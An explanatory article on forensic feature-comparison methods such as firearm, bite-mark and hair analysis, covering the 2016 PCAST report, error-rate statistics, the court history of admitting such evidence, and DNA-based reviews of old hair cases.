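# Forensic feature-comparison methods and the 2016 PCAST report on their validity

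## What forensic comparison is and how its accuracy is measured

In forensic feature comparison, an examiner compares the visible or measured features of two samples to judge whether they came from the same source. A laboratory may compare a fingerprint from a window frame with a suspect's inked prints, or a bullet from a wall with one fired from a seized rifle. The item of unknown origin is called the questioned sample, and the reference item, whose origin the laboratory knows, is called the known sample. The examiner forms an opinion about their source and, if the case goes to trial, may testify to it before a jury as an expert witness.

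Courts adopted fingerprint comparison and similar methods without proof that they were reliable, according to the National Academies' *Reference Guide on Forensic Feature Comparison Evidence* (2025), a handbook chapter for federal judges. In 2009 the National Research Council (NRC), which carries out studies for the Academies, concluded that nobody had rigorously shown that any of these methods, except DNA analysis, could consistently link evidence to a particular person or object. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of scientists and engineers appointed by the president, returned to the question in 2016. Its report, *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, mainly argues that a method's accuracy must be established by tests with known answers, and that experience and professional custom cannot replace such tests.

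Other institutions were also involved in the dispute that followed. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, reviews the science behind individual methods and hosts the committees that draft standards for examiners. The Department of Justice runs the FBI Laboratory and sets the wording that its examiners may use in court. The Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners (AFTE) is the leading professional body for people who compare bullets and cartridge cases. In federal court, the judge decides whether a jury may hear an examiner, a duty lawyers call gatekeeping, under the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses* (2023). The side that calls the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and applies those methods reliably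 to the case.

### One cartridge case and one gun

Suppose police find a fired cartridge case on a pavement and later seize a semi-automatic pistol from a suspect. A cartridge case is the brass cylinder that holds the powder and grips the bullet. When someone pulls the trigger, the firing pin strikes the primer, a small amount of explosive in the base of the case. The primer ignites the powder, and the resulting gas drives the bullet out of the barrel and pushes the case back against the breech face, the steel surface behind it. Brass is softer than steel, so the firing pin leaves a dent in the case and the breech face leaves an impression. The extractor and ejector, the parts that pull out the empty case and throw it from the gun, also leave marks.

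The case from the pavement is the questioned sample. To get known samples, called test fires, the examiner fires the pistol in the laboratory with ammunition of the same calibre, design and composition, and keeps the cases. Under OSAC's *Standard Test Method for the Examination and Comparison of Toolmarks* (2025), a proposal from the committees that NIST hosts, the examiner first compares the test fires with one another to learn which marks the pistol reproduces from shot to shot. The examiner then puts the questioned case under one side of a comparison microscope and a test fire under the other, and views both at once.

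Some of the marks are class characteristics, which come from the manufacturer's design: the calibre, the shape of the firing pin, the position of the ejector, and the general pattern on the breech face. If these differ, the examiner must report that the pistol did not fire the case. If they match, the case could still have come from any other pistol with the same design features, and there may be thousands.

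Examiners narrow thousands of pistols to one by relying on individual characteristics, the random imperfections that machining, wear, corrosion and damage leave on a metal surface. They assume that no two guns carry the same set. The National Academies point out that this assumption currently has no statistical basis, and that nobody knows how common particular imperfections are. PCAST thought the argument over uniqueness was largely a distraction. Marks can be informative without being unique if someone has measured how accurately examiners read them.

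Subclass characteristics fall between class and individual characteristics. A single cutting tool may leave nearly the same marks on parts made one after another, so several pistols made in sequence can share fine detail that looks random and misleads examiners. OSAC lists warning signs, such as coarse, evenly spaced lines that run the full length of a surface, and bars examiners from basing an identification on marks that may be subclass. Examiners must also use judgment to decide which marks those are.

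The examiner reaches one of three conclusions, which the Department of Justice's *Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports for the Forensic Firearms/Toolmarks Discipline* (2023) defines for federal examiners. An identification is the opinion that both marks came from the same source, because the class characteristics agree and the individual ones correspond so well that the examiner would not expect to find the combination in another gun. An exclusion is the opinion that they came from different sources. An inconclusive result means that the class characteristics agree but the individual ones are too few or too poor to support either of the other conclusions. AFTE (1992) subdivides inconclusive results by whether the individual characteristics lean towards agreement, disagreement or neither. The Department of Justice also tells its examiners that a conclusion is their own decision, not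 based on statistical measurement, and forbids them to claim a zero error rate.

### Subjective and objective methods

AFTE's theory of identification requires "sufficient agreement" to attribute two marks to the same tool. *Sufficient Agreement and Best Known Nonmatch*, a lesson from Florida International University's course for firearm examiners, says this agreement must exceed the closest resemblance that the individual examiner has seen between marks from different tools. Two examiners with different training may therefore use different thresholds, and neither could express theirs as a number. PCAST called AFTE's definition circular, because agreement counts as sufficient once the examiner is convinced that a different origin is extremely unlikely.

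A method of this kind is subjective in PCAST's sense because human judgment plays a significant part in choosing the features or in deciding whether they are similar enough. In an objective method, these decisions follow standardized, measurable steps that a machine, or a person exercising little judgment, can carry out. A subjective method may still be accurate, but its accuracy has to be checked differently.

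Analysis of DNA from a single person, rather than a mixture, is the model of an objective method. The laboratory examines fixed places in the genome, or loci, where a short sequence repeats a variable number of times. At each locus a person has two variants, or alleles, one from each parent, which the laboratory tells apart by length. Automated equipment measures those lengths with a standard deviation of about 0.05 base pairs, the units of DNA length. Mistaking one length for the next would take an error of half a base pair, ten times the standard deviation. Two complete profiles match if their lists of alleles are the same.

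The laboratory then calculates how often an unrelated person would match by chance, a step with no counterpart in firearm comparison. It can do this because researchers have measured how common each allele is in several populations. If someone carries two different alleles at a locus, with frequencies of 10 and 20 percent, then 2 × 0.10 × 0.20, or 4 percent, of people should have that pair. Multiplying such figures across the 13 loci that laboratories used at the time of the PCAST report typically gave a chance of less than 1 in 10 billion. The calculation needs a correction because alleles within a population are not fully independent. The chance of a match is also far higher for close relatives.

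Scientists can test each of these steps separately. DNA laboratories still make mistakes, mostly by mixing up or contaminating samples, and PCAST warned that such failures may be hundreds of times more common than chance matches. Investigators in Germany spent years searching for a woman whose DNA had turned up at more than 40 crime scenes before they found that it came from a worker at the factory that made the swabs.

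### Measuring accuracy against known answers

In a cartridge case comparison, choosing the features, comparing them and applying the threshold all happen in the examiner's head, so researchers can't test these steps separately. Instead, they give many examiners many samples and score the answers, which PCAST calls a black-box study. This requires ground truth, meaning the correct answer to each test item, known independently of the examiner's judgment. Ground truth is easy to produce for cartridge cases because researchers can fire the guns themselves and record which gun each case came from.

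Examiners rarely learn whether their conclusions in ordinary casework were correct, so neither a count of known mistakes nor long experience reliably measures their accuracy. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit once testified that the error rate was one in 11 million cases, because the bureau had made 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of only one mistake. As PCAST observed, this figure assumes that every mistake came to light. The Department of Justice now forbids its firearms examiners to cite the number of examinations they have done as a direct measure of their accuracy.

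Researchers can also measure consistency. Repeatability is how often the same examiner reaches the same result when examining the same samples again, and reproducibility is how often different examiners reach the same result on the same samples. A recent study by NIST and the research organization Noblis set out to assess both the accuracy and the reproducibility of bullet comparisons (Bullet Black Box Working Group, 2025). Consistency does not establish accuracy, because examiners who have all learned to trust the same misleading mark will agree on the wrong answer. A second examiner's agreement is therefore weaker support for an identification than a jury may assume.

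Measuring accuracy requires two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of same-source comparisons that examiners call identifications, and the false positive rate is the share of different-source comparisons that they call identifications. If a test has 1,000 pairs of each kind, and examiners identify 900 of the same-source pairs and 20 of the different-source pairs, the sensitivity is 90 percent and the false positive rate is 2 percent. Either number alone can make a method look better than it is. An examiner who called every pair an identification would have a sensitivity of 100 percent, but also a false positive rate of 100 percent. When examiners give inconclusive answers, both rates depend on whether those answers are counted in the denominator. PCAST wanted them excluded before anyone quotes a false positive rate to a jury.

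A false positive rate is also an average that includes errors from both coincidental resemblance and human mistakes. It may understate the risk for a corroded or damaged cartridge case if the test used clean ones. PCAST thought the rate should certainly be below 5 percent for a method to count as reliable, and much lower for some uses.

### What a test without errors shows

Suppose examiners judge 20 different-source pairs and make no false identification. The observed false positive rate is zero, but a test that small could easily miss a real problem. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of avoiding a false identification on one pair is 1 − *p*, and the chance of avoiding it on *n* independent pairs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper 95 percent confidence bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

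(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For *n* = 20 this gives 1 − 0.861, or about 14 percent. A method that falsely identified one in seven different-source pairs would still make no false identifications in a 20-pair test about one time in twenty. With 10 pairs the bound is 26 percent, and with 100 it is 3 percent. Getting it below 1 percent takes about 300 pairs. For larger tests, the bound is approximately 3 divided by *n*.

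Such bounds have several accepted formulas. For zero errors in 100 tests, the four that PCAST lists give bounds from 1.9 to 3.2 percent. The number of tests affects the bound much more than the choice of formula does. PCAST says there is a 5 percent chance that the true rate is above the bound, which is slightly imprecise. The 5 percent is the chance of seeing so few errors if the true rate equaled the bound.

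The calculation is also valid only if the tests are independent. A hundred comparisons by two examiners, all involving the same pair of guns, provide less information than a hundred spread over many examiners and guns. The bound applies only to material like that used in the test.

### What a match proves

When an examiner declares a match (an identification), jurors want to know how likely it is that the pistol fired the cartridge case. That probability depends on sensitivity, the false positive rate and the prior odds, which are the odds that the pistol was the source given all the other evidence.

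With a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 2 percent, a match is 0.90 / 0.02 = 45 times as likely if the pistol fired the cartridge case as if it did not. By Bayes' theorem, a match therefore multiplies the odds that the pistol fired the case by 45. If the other evidence puts the probability that it did at 1 percent, the odds before the match are 1 to 99. After the match they are 45 to 99, which is a probability of 45 / (45 + 99), or about 31 percent.

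Out of 10,000 comparisons with these prior odds, 100 involve the right gun and 9,900 the wrong one. Examiners correctly report a match in 90 of the 100. They also wrongly report a match in 2 percent of the 9,900, or 198. So only 90 of the 288 reported matches are correct.

A false positive rate is the chance of a match when two samples come from different sources. Treating it as the chance that two matching samples come from different sources is a mistake statisticians call the fallacy of the transposed conditional. A false positive rate of 2 percent therefore does not make a match 98 percent certain. The National Academies illustrate the fallacy with a DNA profile that one person in a million carries. In a country of 300 million, about 300 people would match by chance, so a match alone does not mean that the chance the suspect is not the source is only one in a million.

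With even prior odds, the match in the pistol example would raise the probability to about 98 percent. If the suspect had instead been found by searching 100,000 candidates, some statisticians would set the prior odds at 1 to 100,000, and the same match would leave the probability below 0.1 percent. Uncertainty about the false positive rate also affects the result. If the only evidence for that rate were 20 tests with no false positives, the rate could be as high as 14 percent. The match would then multiply the odds by as little as 6.5, and the 31 percent probability would fall to about 6 percent.

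PCAST acknowledged that this calculation is awkward to use in court, because people disagree about prior odds and many jurors may not follow the math. Some commentators would instead tell jurors the measured rates and let them weigh the evidence. In PCAST's illustration, a juror hears that a test has a false positive rate of 1 in 100 and that two witnesses place the defendant 1,000 miles from the crime, and concludes that the match was probably a false positive.

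## How courts came to accept bite-mark, hair and firearm comparison

Courts let juries hear testimony based on all three methods before anyone had measured a false positive rate for any of them. Judges looked mainly at the witness's background and earlier court rulings.

### Firearms and Calvin Goddard

Judges did not immediately accept firearm comparison. In a California murder case that reached the state supreme court in 1906, a witness had fired the suspected revolver and found that its bullets matched those from the bodies. The trial judge struck the testimony, reasoning that an average juror could compare bullets unaided, and gave the jury the bullets. In 1923 the Illinois Supreme Court rejected as "preposterous" a police officer's claim that a bullet came from one particular Colt pistol, because hundreds or thousands of Colts of that model had identical rifling, the spiral grooves that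 make a bullet spin. *Judging Firearms Evidence* (2024), a law review study of more than 300 American rulings, describes both cases. The Illinois court was right about rifling, which is a class characteristic, and the officer had offered little to show that finer marks could distinguish one Colt from another.

Other courts required less support for firearm comparison. In 1902 Oliver Wendell Holmes, then chief justice of Massachusetts, upheld the admission of testimony that a rusty rifle barrel had marked the fatal bullets, and called the suggested sources of error "trifling". In *Laney v. United States* (1923), witnesses told a Washington, D.C., court that a bullet from the dead man's head came from the defendant's pistol. The appeals court held in one sentence that the testimony was competent, especially since the defendant admitted firing at a crowd. CSAFE, a research centre for forensic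 statistics, records "No analysis" of the method in its database entry for *Laney v. United States*.

The same court decided Frye v. United States, a case about an early lie detector, that same year. Under Frye, scientific evidence was admissible only if it had "general acceptance" among specialists in the field, and most American courts eventually adopted that test. None of the eleven firearm rulings from 1923 to 1930 in the law review study cites Frye. The test would have been easy to meet, since the specialists were firearm examiners, who accepted firearm comparison.

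Opinion shifted in the late 1920s, largely because of Calvin Goddard, an army major who ran a private laboratory and promoted the comparison microscope. In Jack v. Commonwealth (1928), Kentucky's highest court relied on his article in *Popular Science Monthly* and declared ballistics an exact science, but it rejected the witnesses in that case because they lacked the instruments and special study the article described. A month later Goddard offered to testify in another Kentucky murder case, Evans v. Commonwealth (1929). He told the jury he had needed only one test to identify the defendant's pistol, and jurors looked through the microscope themselves. The court allowed his testimony as ordinary opinion, like that of a witness who says he smelled gasoline. Courts elsewhere nevertheless cited Evans for decades as authority for admitting firearms experts. The Federal Judicial Center's *Reference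 Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2011), an earlier edition of the federal judges' handbook, recounts that Illinois reversed its position in 1930.

The comparison microscope made the marks that pistols leave on ammunition easier to see, and a juror could confirm that two sets lined up. But nobody had established how often marks from two different pistols would line up equally well.

### Bite marks

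Bite-mark comparison grew out of identifying bodies by their teeth, where a dentist can compare a full set of teeth with X-rays and treatment records. A bite mark, by contrast, usually records only the edges of four to eight front teeth, in skin that stretches, swells and heals.

The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals decided the first reported American bite-mark case, *Doyle v. State*, in 1954. After a burglary at a grocery, the sheriff found a piece of cheese with tooth marks in it and asked a man already in jail for drunkenness to bite another piece. A state firearms examiner made plaster casts of both pieces and measured them with calipers. He and a dentist each concluded that the same teeth had bitten both. On appeal, the defendant's lawyer argued only that biting the cheese amounted to a confession made without the required warning. The court rejected that argument and never considered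 whether the comparison was reliable.

Some dentists were wary of extending bite-mark comparison from food to skin. One in Britain had people bite into food and concluded in 1960 that courts should never admit identifications from bite marks bruised into skin (Sauerwein, Butler and colleagues, *Bitemark Analysis*, a 2022 review for NIST).

The decisive ruling on bites in skin was the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Marx* (1975). In February 1974, someone strangled an elderly woman and left a deep bite on her nose. Walter Marx rented a room from her on weekends. Investigators took a cast of the wound about seven weeks later, after an autopsy, embalming, burial and exhumation. Three dentists compared it with casts of Marx's teeth, agreed on 17 identifying characteristics, and testified that he had made the bite. One said he had no doubt. Another, who had declined to testify about bites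 in earlier cases because the marks were too poor, called this one the clearest he had ever seen.

The California Court of Appeal acknowledged that identifying people from bite marks was not an established science, and that it had no evidence of systematic experiments. It allowed the testimony anyway, holding that general acceptance did not determine admissibility. The judges reasoned that a court must take a lie-detector expert's assumptions on faith, whereas the trial judge in this case, sitting without a jury, could look at the models and photographs himself. They also noted that the dentists had used established techniques such as X-rays and microscopy.

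X-rays and microscopes can record a wound and a set of teeth accurately. But determining whether only one person's teeth could have made the wound also requires knowing how many other people have similar teeth and how often dentists confuse them. The trial judge could see a resemblance to Marx's teeth, but he could not learn either of these things from it. He seems to have sensed the difficulty, since he remarked that the bite mark alone might have left him with a reasonable doubt.

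Later courts overlooked how unusual the Marx bite was. By 1992, according to the Federal Judicial Center, bite-mark evidence had appeared in 193 reported cases and 35 states had accepted it. A Missouri court called it "an exact science" in 1980, and an Arizona court held in 1990 that judges could admit it without first deciding whether it was reliable. The dentists in these cases had no agreed standard for a match and relied on anywhere from eight to 52 points of similarity.

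Ted Bundy's trial in 1979 made bite-mark comparison famous. Bundy was accused of killing two students in a Florida State University sorority house, where the attacker had bitten one of the victims. Two forensic dentists matched the mark to Bundy's teeth, one of them by laying a transparent outline of the teeth over an enlarged photograph. The trial was televised nationally, the jury convicted him, and Florida's supreme court upheld the use of the evidence in 1984. Few people doubt that Bundy was guilty, but one correct match, in a case with other evidence against him, does not show how often dentists would match a mark to the teeth of an innocent person.

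In 1984 the American Board of Forensic Odontology, which certifies forensic dentists, tried to standardize bite-mark comparison by issuing guidelines with a scoring sheet that awarded points for matching features. One of the dentists from the Marx case told the Los Angeles Times in 1988 that a colleague using the guidelines could reliably testify "to a medical and dental certainty". That same year, the committee that drafted the scoring system advised dentists not to rely on precise point counts in court until there was more research.

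### Hair

The first published American opinion on hair comparison came from Wisconsin in 1882. An expert in the case had compared hairs under a microscope and testified that they came from the same source. In the modern procedure, the examiner may take about 50 hairs from different parts of a suspect's scalp, because hairs from one head vary. The examiner mounts them on slides beside the questioned hair and compares features such as colour, diameter, scale pattern and pigment distribution. If the hairs look alike, the examiner reports that they are microscopically indistinguishable, or that the questioned hair is consistent with the suspect's.

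How much a match proves depends on how many other people have hair that looks the same, and nobody had reliable figures. Two Canadian researchers, B. D. Gaudette and E. S. Keeping, made the best-known attempt to supply them in the 1970s. They classified hairs by 23 characteristics, compared hairs from different people, and counted the pairs they could not tell apart. They put the chance of a false match at 1 in 4,500 for scalp hair and 1 in 800 for pubic hair. The Federal Judicial Center lists several objections. The scalp study included 92 white people, six Asians and two African Americans. Its estimate is also the chance that hairs from different people will look the same, which is different from the chance that a reported match is wrong.

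The FBI did much to spread hair comparison. By its own later account, it taught two-week courses over about 25 years to several hundred state and local hair examiners, who took its way of describing results back to their laboratories. Some FBI examiners told jurors how many thousands of hairs they had examined and how rarely they had been unable to tell two people's hair apart. That statistic has the same flaw as the FBI fingerprint chief's figure of one error in 11 million, because an examiner who wrongly matches a stranger's hair to a suspect will usually count the case as a success.

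Hair and fibre evidence was prominent in the prosecutions of Bundy and of Wayne Williams, whom the police suspected of a series of child murders in Atlanta. Those cases strengthened the reputation of such evidence.

### How authority accumulated

Once a few courts had admitted a method, later courts needed to do little more than cite them. *Judging Firearms Evidence* found 40 firearm rulings from 1931 to 1970, which discussed the method less and less over time. In 1947 an Alabama court declined to explain why such testimony was admissible, saying it had often stated the principles before, but none of its earlier opinions had set out the reasoning. In 1951 a Maryland court cited Holmes's 1902 opinion and the *Evans* decision to uphold an identification from faint marks, although the evidence did not rule out that a different type of pistol had fired the bullets. Trial judges deferred to the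 experts and appeals courts deferred to the trial judges, so many rulings could accept a method with very little independent scrutiny.

Once courts had accepted the method, defense lawyers mostly challenged the witness's qualifications, which courts measured by years of experience and number of cases. At the 1921 murder trial of the anarchists Nicola Sacco and Bartolomeo Vanzetti, one firearms witness described 30 years in the ammunition business and a state pistol championship, according to the transcript at Famous Trials. An Arizona judge in the early 1920s admitted a witness as a "semi-expert", a case that the Global Forensic and Justice Center's *Firearm Examiner Training* presents as a milestone for the profession. A Missouri witness in 1936 was testifying in his 191st trial. Each new appearance made the next one easier to justify. These credentials showed that witnesses were familiar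 with guns and courtrooms, but not how often they were right.

Some judges objected. In 1948, New Mexico's supreme court reversed a conviction because the expert had stated as a fact that the defendant's gun fired the fatal bullet. The court warned that a witness who believes he cannot make an error may be mistaken. But its complaint was about how the witness had expressed himself, and it described firearm comparison as almost an exact science.

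Cross-examination is supposed to expose weak testimony, but defence lawyers had no error rates to put to a witness and sometimes no record of the comparison. A Utah examiner in the 1980s could not exactly describe the marks he had matched and had brought no photographs, but the state's supreme court still upheld his testimony. In Delaware v. Fensterer (1985), an FBI analyst testified that a hair found in a murder investigation had been forcibly pulled out, but he could not remember which of three methods he had used to reach that conclusion. The US Supreme Court found no violation of the defendant's right to confront witnesses, since his lawyer had been free to question the analyst. Such questioning could show that the analyst had a poor memory, but not how often opinions like his were wrong.

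### The AFTE theory of identification

It became common for firearm examiners to claim a match "to the exclusion of all other firearms in the world". The National Research Council objected in 2008 that this wording presented a subjective judgment as an extreme probability and implied an error rate of zero.

The profession's own account of its reasoning is more guarded. A committee of AFTE, the examiners' association, drew it up in 1985, according to the Global Forensic and Justice Center's *AFTE Theory of Identification*. In its current form, AFTE's *Theory of Identification as it Relates to Toolmarks* (2011), the argument runs as follows:

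1. An examiner may conclude that two marks have a common origin when their surface contours are in "sufficient agreement".
2. To judge agreement, the examiner compares the height or depth, width, curvature and spacing of individual peaks, ridges and furrows.
3. The agreement is significant if it exceeds the best agreement known between marks from different tools and is consistent with the agreement between marks from the same tool.
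4. "Sufficient agreement" then means that the likelihood of another tool having made the mark is so remote that it is a "practical impossibility".
5. The interpretation is subjective, and rests on scientific principles and the examiner's training and experience.

PCAST's charge of circularity concerns the fourth step, which seems to treat agreement as sufficient whenever the examiner is convinced. AFTE responded in a 2023 rebuttal to a Maryland court that had cited the charge. It argued that PCAST had passed over the third step, in which the examiner relies on experience with marks whose true source is known. It also denied that the examiner decides what is practically impossible. It argued that studies establish this, including many on tools made one after another, whose marks should be the hardest to tell apart.

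The reply answers the charge in its narrow form, because "more alike than any marks I have seen from different tools" is a real threshold that two marks can fail to meet. But meeting it is far from making a different source practically impossible. Suppose an examiner has studied 999 pairs of marks from different tools and remembers the closest pair. If the next different-source pair is drawn from the same kind of material, any of the 1,000 pairs is equally likely to be the closest, so there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the new pair will be more alike than all the others. For an examiner who has studied only 99 pairs, the chance is 1 in 100. The theory gives no way to tell whether the real risk of a false identification is higher or lower than this. It could be lower, because the marks must also look like same-source marks and because training pairs may be unusually similar, or higher, if the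 examiner's memory or judgment is inconsistent.

AFTE also explained that "likelihood" in the theory is not a statistical term and should be read as "opportunity", and that "another tool" means a single random tool, not every other tool. On that reading, the theory never justified excluding all other firearms in the world. If one pistol in a million would produce marks this close by chance, then about ten in a population of ten million would. If studies determine what is practically impossible, the theory's reliability depends on the error rates in those studies, which is close to what PCAST argued.

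### Experience as evidence of accuracy

Practitioners have a reasonable case for relying on experience. Trainees work with marks whose source their instructors know, so they can find out when they are wrong. Most laboratories have a second examiner check the result. People in many occupations also learn to see distinctions that they cannot reduce to rules, so the lack of a numerical threshold does not prove a lack of skill. The marks also carry information, and even the critical 2008 report accepted that guns leave some marks that recur from shot to shot. NIST's *Foundational Overview of Firearm and Toolmark Identification as a Science* says that a properly trained and competent examiner can trace a mark to the tool that made it "with great accuracy".

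Casework can't confirm how accurate an examiner is, because the examiner rarely learns the true answer. In 1955 an Alabama court heard from a witness who had worked on three to four thousand cases. Suppose that the police had sent him the wrong gun in 2,000 of those cases, and that his false positive rate, with inconclusive answers counted in the denominator, was 5 percent. He would have made 100 false identifications and might never have learned of any of them.

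The case outcomes an examiner hears about do not reliably show whether an identification was correct. A jury may convict because it believed the examiner, and a defendant may plead guilty because he expects a jury to do the same. A mistaken identification can therefore lead to a conviction or plea that the examiner takes as confirmation. Over a long career, an examiner can become faster and more confident without becoming more accurate. The National Academies cite research on fingerprint examiners which concluded that credentials and experience are often poor indicators of proficiency.

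### Early proficiency tests

A proficiency test supplies the missing feedback, because the organization that prepares the samples knows the answers. The federally funded Crime Laboratory Proficiency Testing Program reported results in 1978, and the Federal Judicial Center summarizes three of its firearms tests. In one, 5.3 percent of the participating laboratories made errors, and in another, 13.6 percent did. In the third, laboratories examined two bullets and two cartridge cases and named the weapon most likely to have fired each, and the error rate was 28.2 percent. These results were far from the near-certainty that juries were hearing about. They are not false positive rates, however, because the first two figures are shares of laboratories and none of the three isolates different-source comparisons.

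The program's advisory committee called the errors in the first two tests "particularly grave in nature" and attributed them to probable carelessness, inexperience or poor supervision. Under that explanation, the fault lies with the people applying the method rather than the method itself, but a defendant is in the same position either way.

Hair results were worse. Fifty-four percent of laboratories made errors on one sample, and 67 percent gave unacceptable answers on another. In follow-up tests between 1980 and 1991, laboratories still had great trouble telling which animal or which part of the human body a hair came from. In a series where examiners had to include or exclude a known source, 74 percent of answers were correct, 8 percent were wrong and 18 percent were inconclusive. Not counting the inconclusive answers, about 10 percent were wrong.

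Firearm examiners did much better in later tests. Across 15 tests with 2,106 comparisons, 88 percent of answers were correct, 1.4 percent were wrong and 10 percent were inconclusive. Excluding inconclusive answers, about 1.6 percent were wrong. In the 1978 program, 91 percent had been correct, 3 percent wrong and 5 percent inconclusive. Part of the improvement may reflect greater caution, since the share of wrong answers halved while the share of inconclusive ones doubled. From 2000 to 2005, fewer than 1 percent of answers were wrong and about 10 percent were inconclusive, and most of the inconclusive answers involved items fired by different guns.

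These results are evidence of skill, but they do not establish an error rate for casework. The laboratories were self-selected, since they took part to seek accreditation, and examiners knew they were being tested. The tests may also have been easy. In a 2005 test, none of the 255 participants gave a wrong answer, and a federal judge observed that this could mean either that the method was foolproof or that the test was elementary.

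The early warnings had little effect in court. In 1985, seven years after the 1978 results, Virginia's supreme court considered a murder case in which a firearms expert had told the jury there was "no margin of error" in his identification. The court allowed the testimony, ruling that the claim affected only how much weight the jury should give it.

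## What DNA tests and laboratory audits revealed about old cases

When the Virginia firearms expert claimed "no margin of error" in 1985, nobody in the courtroom could check this. DNA testing reached American courts a few years later and made it possible to check some older comparisons. If a hair or a trace of saliva had survived in storage, a laboratory could test it long after the trial. DNA can seldom show which gun fired a bullet, so in firearms cases investigators have mostly had to ask other examiners to re-examine the evidence.

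### Hair comparisons checked against DNA

A shed hair without its root rarely yields a full DNA profile, but its shaft contains mitochondrial DNA, a small separate set of genes that people inherit from their mothers. A clear difference in this DNA shows that two hairs came from different people. A match does not prove that they came from the same person, because relatives on the mother's side and some unrelated people share the same mitochondrial DNA.

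In *Correlation of microscopic and mitochondrial DNA analysis of hairs* (2002), FBI scientists Houck and Budowle reviewed 170 examinations of hairs that the bureau's laboratory had received between 1996 and 2000. In 80 of them, the examiner had reported an association, meaning that the questioned hair looked like the known hairs under the microscope. Mitochondrial DNA showed that in nine of the 80, or 11 percent, the hairs came from different people. The true number may be higher, because different people can have the same mitochondrial DNA.

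The 11 percent is the share of reported associations that were wrong, not the false positive rate. Calculating that rate would also require the number of correct exclusions, and the Department of Justice noted in 2016 that the paper did not report this number. PCAST agreed, but considered the 11 percent far more important because it came from real casework.

Other results from the study still allow a rough estimate of the false positive rate. DNA testing also excluded every hair that examiners had excluded, so they had missed no true matches among the hairs on which they reached a conclusion. A later analysis found that they were 2.9 times as likely to report an association when the DNA matched as when it differed. Together these results imply about 26 different-source pairs and a false positive rate of 9 in 26, or 35 percent, excluding inconclusive results. The sample is so small that any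 rate from about 20 to 59 percent would fit the data. Even that range may be too high for hair comparison in general, because examiners had less reason to send a hair for DNA testing once they had excluded it.

As with any match, the share of wrong associations also depends on how often the police have the right suspect. If examiners associated every same-source pair and 35 percent of different-source pairs, 8 percent of their associations would be wrong when the suspect was the source in 80 of 100 comparisons. That share would rise to 58 percent if the suspect was the source in only 20.

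The Department of Justice argued that a wrong association was a limitation of the method, not an error, since hairs from two people can look the same. PCAST called this disingenuous, because prosecutors present the resemblance to a jury as evidence against the defendant. The distinction still matters for the remedy, because better training might help examiners who misread hairs but can't help if many people's hairs are indistinguishable.

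The law professor David Kaye argued that a resemblance between hairs is at least slightly informative (Kaye 2015, *Ultracrepidarianism in Forensic Science*). "Slightly" seems right, because if the other evidence gives a 1 percent chance that the hair is the suspect's, an association 2.9 times as likely for the true source as for someone else raises that chance to just under 3 percent.

### What FBI examiners told juries

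At Santae Tribble's murder trial in Washington, D.C., an FBI analyst testified that hairs from the investigation matched Tribble's "in all microscopic characteristics" and that he had very rarely seen two people's hair look alike. The prosecutor told the jury there was perhaps one chance in 10 million that the hair was someone else's. Tribble spent 23 years in prison. DNA tests later showed that the 13 hairs came from three other people and a dog, according to the University of Virginia School of Law's *Bad Hair*.

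Tribble was one of three men whose exonerations led the FBI and the Department of Justice to review old hair cases. The agencies worked with the Innocence Project, which seeks to free wrongly convicted prisoners, and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL). The FBI never published the review's methods, but *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent* (Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs them from public records and documents released under freedom of information law.

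By 2018 the reviewers had found 23,557 cases involving hair comparison. They kept those in which the hair evidence counted against a defendant who was later convicted, the FBI had done the work before 2000, and nobody had tested the hair's DNA. That left 3,499 cases. The reviewers read the trial transcript if they could get one and the laboratory report if they could not. Under a standard that the four organizations had agreed in 2012, they marked a statement as erroneous if the examiner did any of the following:

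- stated or implied that the hair came from one particular person and nobody else
- gave a probability, or called such a resemblance rare, in a way that suggested valid statistics
- cited the number of hairs examined in the past, and how few had been indistinguishable, to support the match

In 2015 the reviewers announced that examiners had made erroneous statements in 257 of 268 trials, or 96 percent. By 2018 the count was 450 of 484, or 93 percent. The Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors in at least 90%* (2015) reported that 26 of 28 FBI examiners had made such statements in testimony or reports. NACDL's *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis Review Project* reported that the testimony came from cases in 41 states.

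The reviewers judged whether examiners had overstated what a resemblance between hairs could prove. They did not re-examine any hairs, and an examiner could overstate the evidence even when the hair really was the defendant's. As Cole and colleagues point out, the 96 percent figure is therefore compatible with any false positive rate from 0 to 100 percent. Some headlines went beyond the review's findings by implying that the FBI had faked the whole field.

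Kaye also doubted that the figure reliably measured overstatement. The FBI has not released the transcripts or the names of the cases, so outside researchers can't check how the reviewers applied their standard. The FBI also has not said how often each kind of error occurred, although telling jurors that a hair could only be the defendant's is much worse than mentioning an examiner's long experience.

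Examiners were more careful in writing than in testimony. Only about half of the 1,729 laboratory reports contained erroneous statements. Cole and colleagues think the most plausible explanation for the difference is that examiners wanted to help win the trial. They also note that testimony is longer than a report, which allows more mistakes, and that cases with transcripts may have differed from those that ended in guilty pleas.

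Careful wording did not prevent wrongful convictions. Cole and colleagues applied the FBI's standard to testimony by state and local examiners in cases that ended in exoneration, and 61 percent of it met the standard. At Steven Avery's 1985 rape trial in Wisconsin, for example, a state analyst called a hair from his shirt "similar" to the victim's and conceded that many people's hairs are consistent with one another. The jury convicted Avery, and DNA later cleared him. When an analyst calls a hair "consistent with" a particular person, jurors do not learn how many other people it could have come from.

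### What happened to the convictions

The Department of Justice offered free DNA testing and promised that in federal cases it would not object if a prisoner had missed a deadline or failed to raise the issue earlier. It could not make that promise for the states, which bring most criminal prosecutions. Thirty-three of the 35 death penalty cases reviewed by 2015 contained errors, and nine of the 35 defendants had already been executed, according to the Innocence Project's *FBI Agents Gave Erroneous Testimony in at least 90% of Microscopic Hair*.

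Some prisoners won relief because of flaws in the testimony itself. In 2016 a Massachusetts judge granted George Perrot a new trial for a 1985 rape because an FBI examiner had overstated the hair evidence, and prosecutors later dropped the charges. *Hair Microscopy* (2018), published by the state's public defender agency, covers his case in its discussion of the legal routes open to others.

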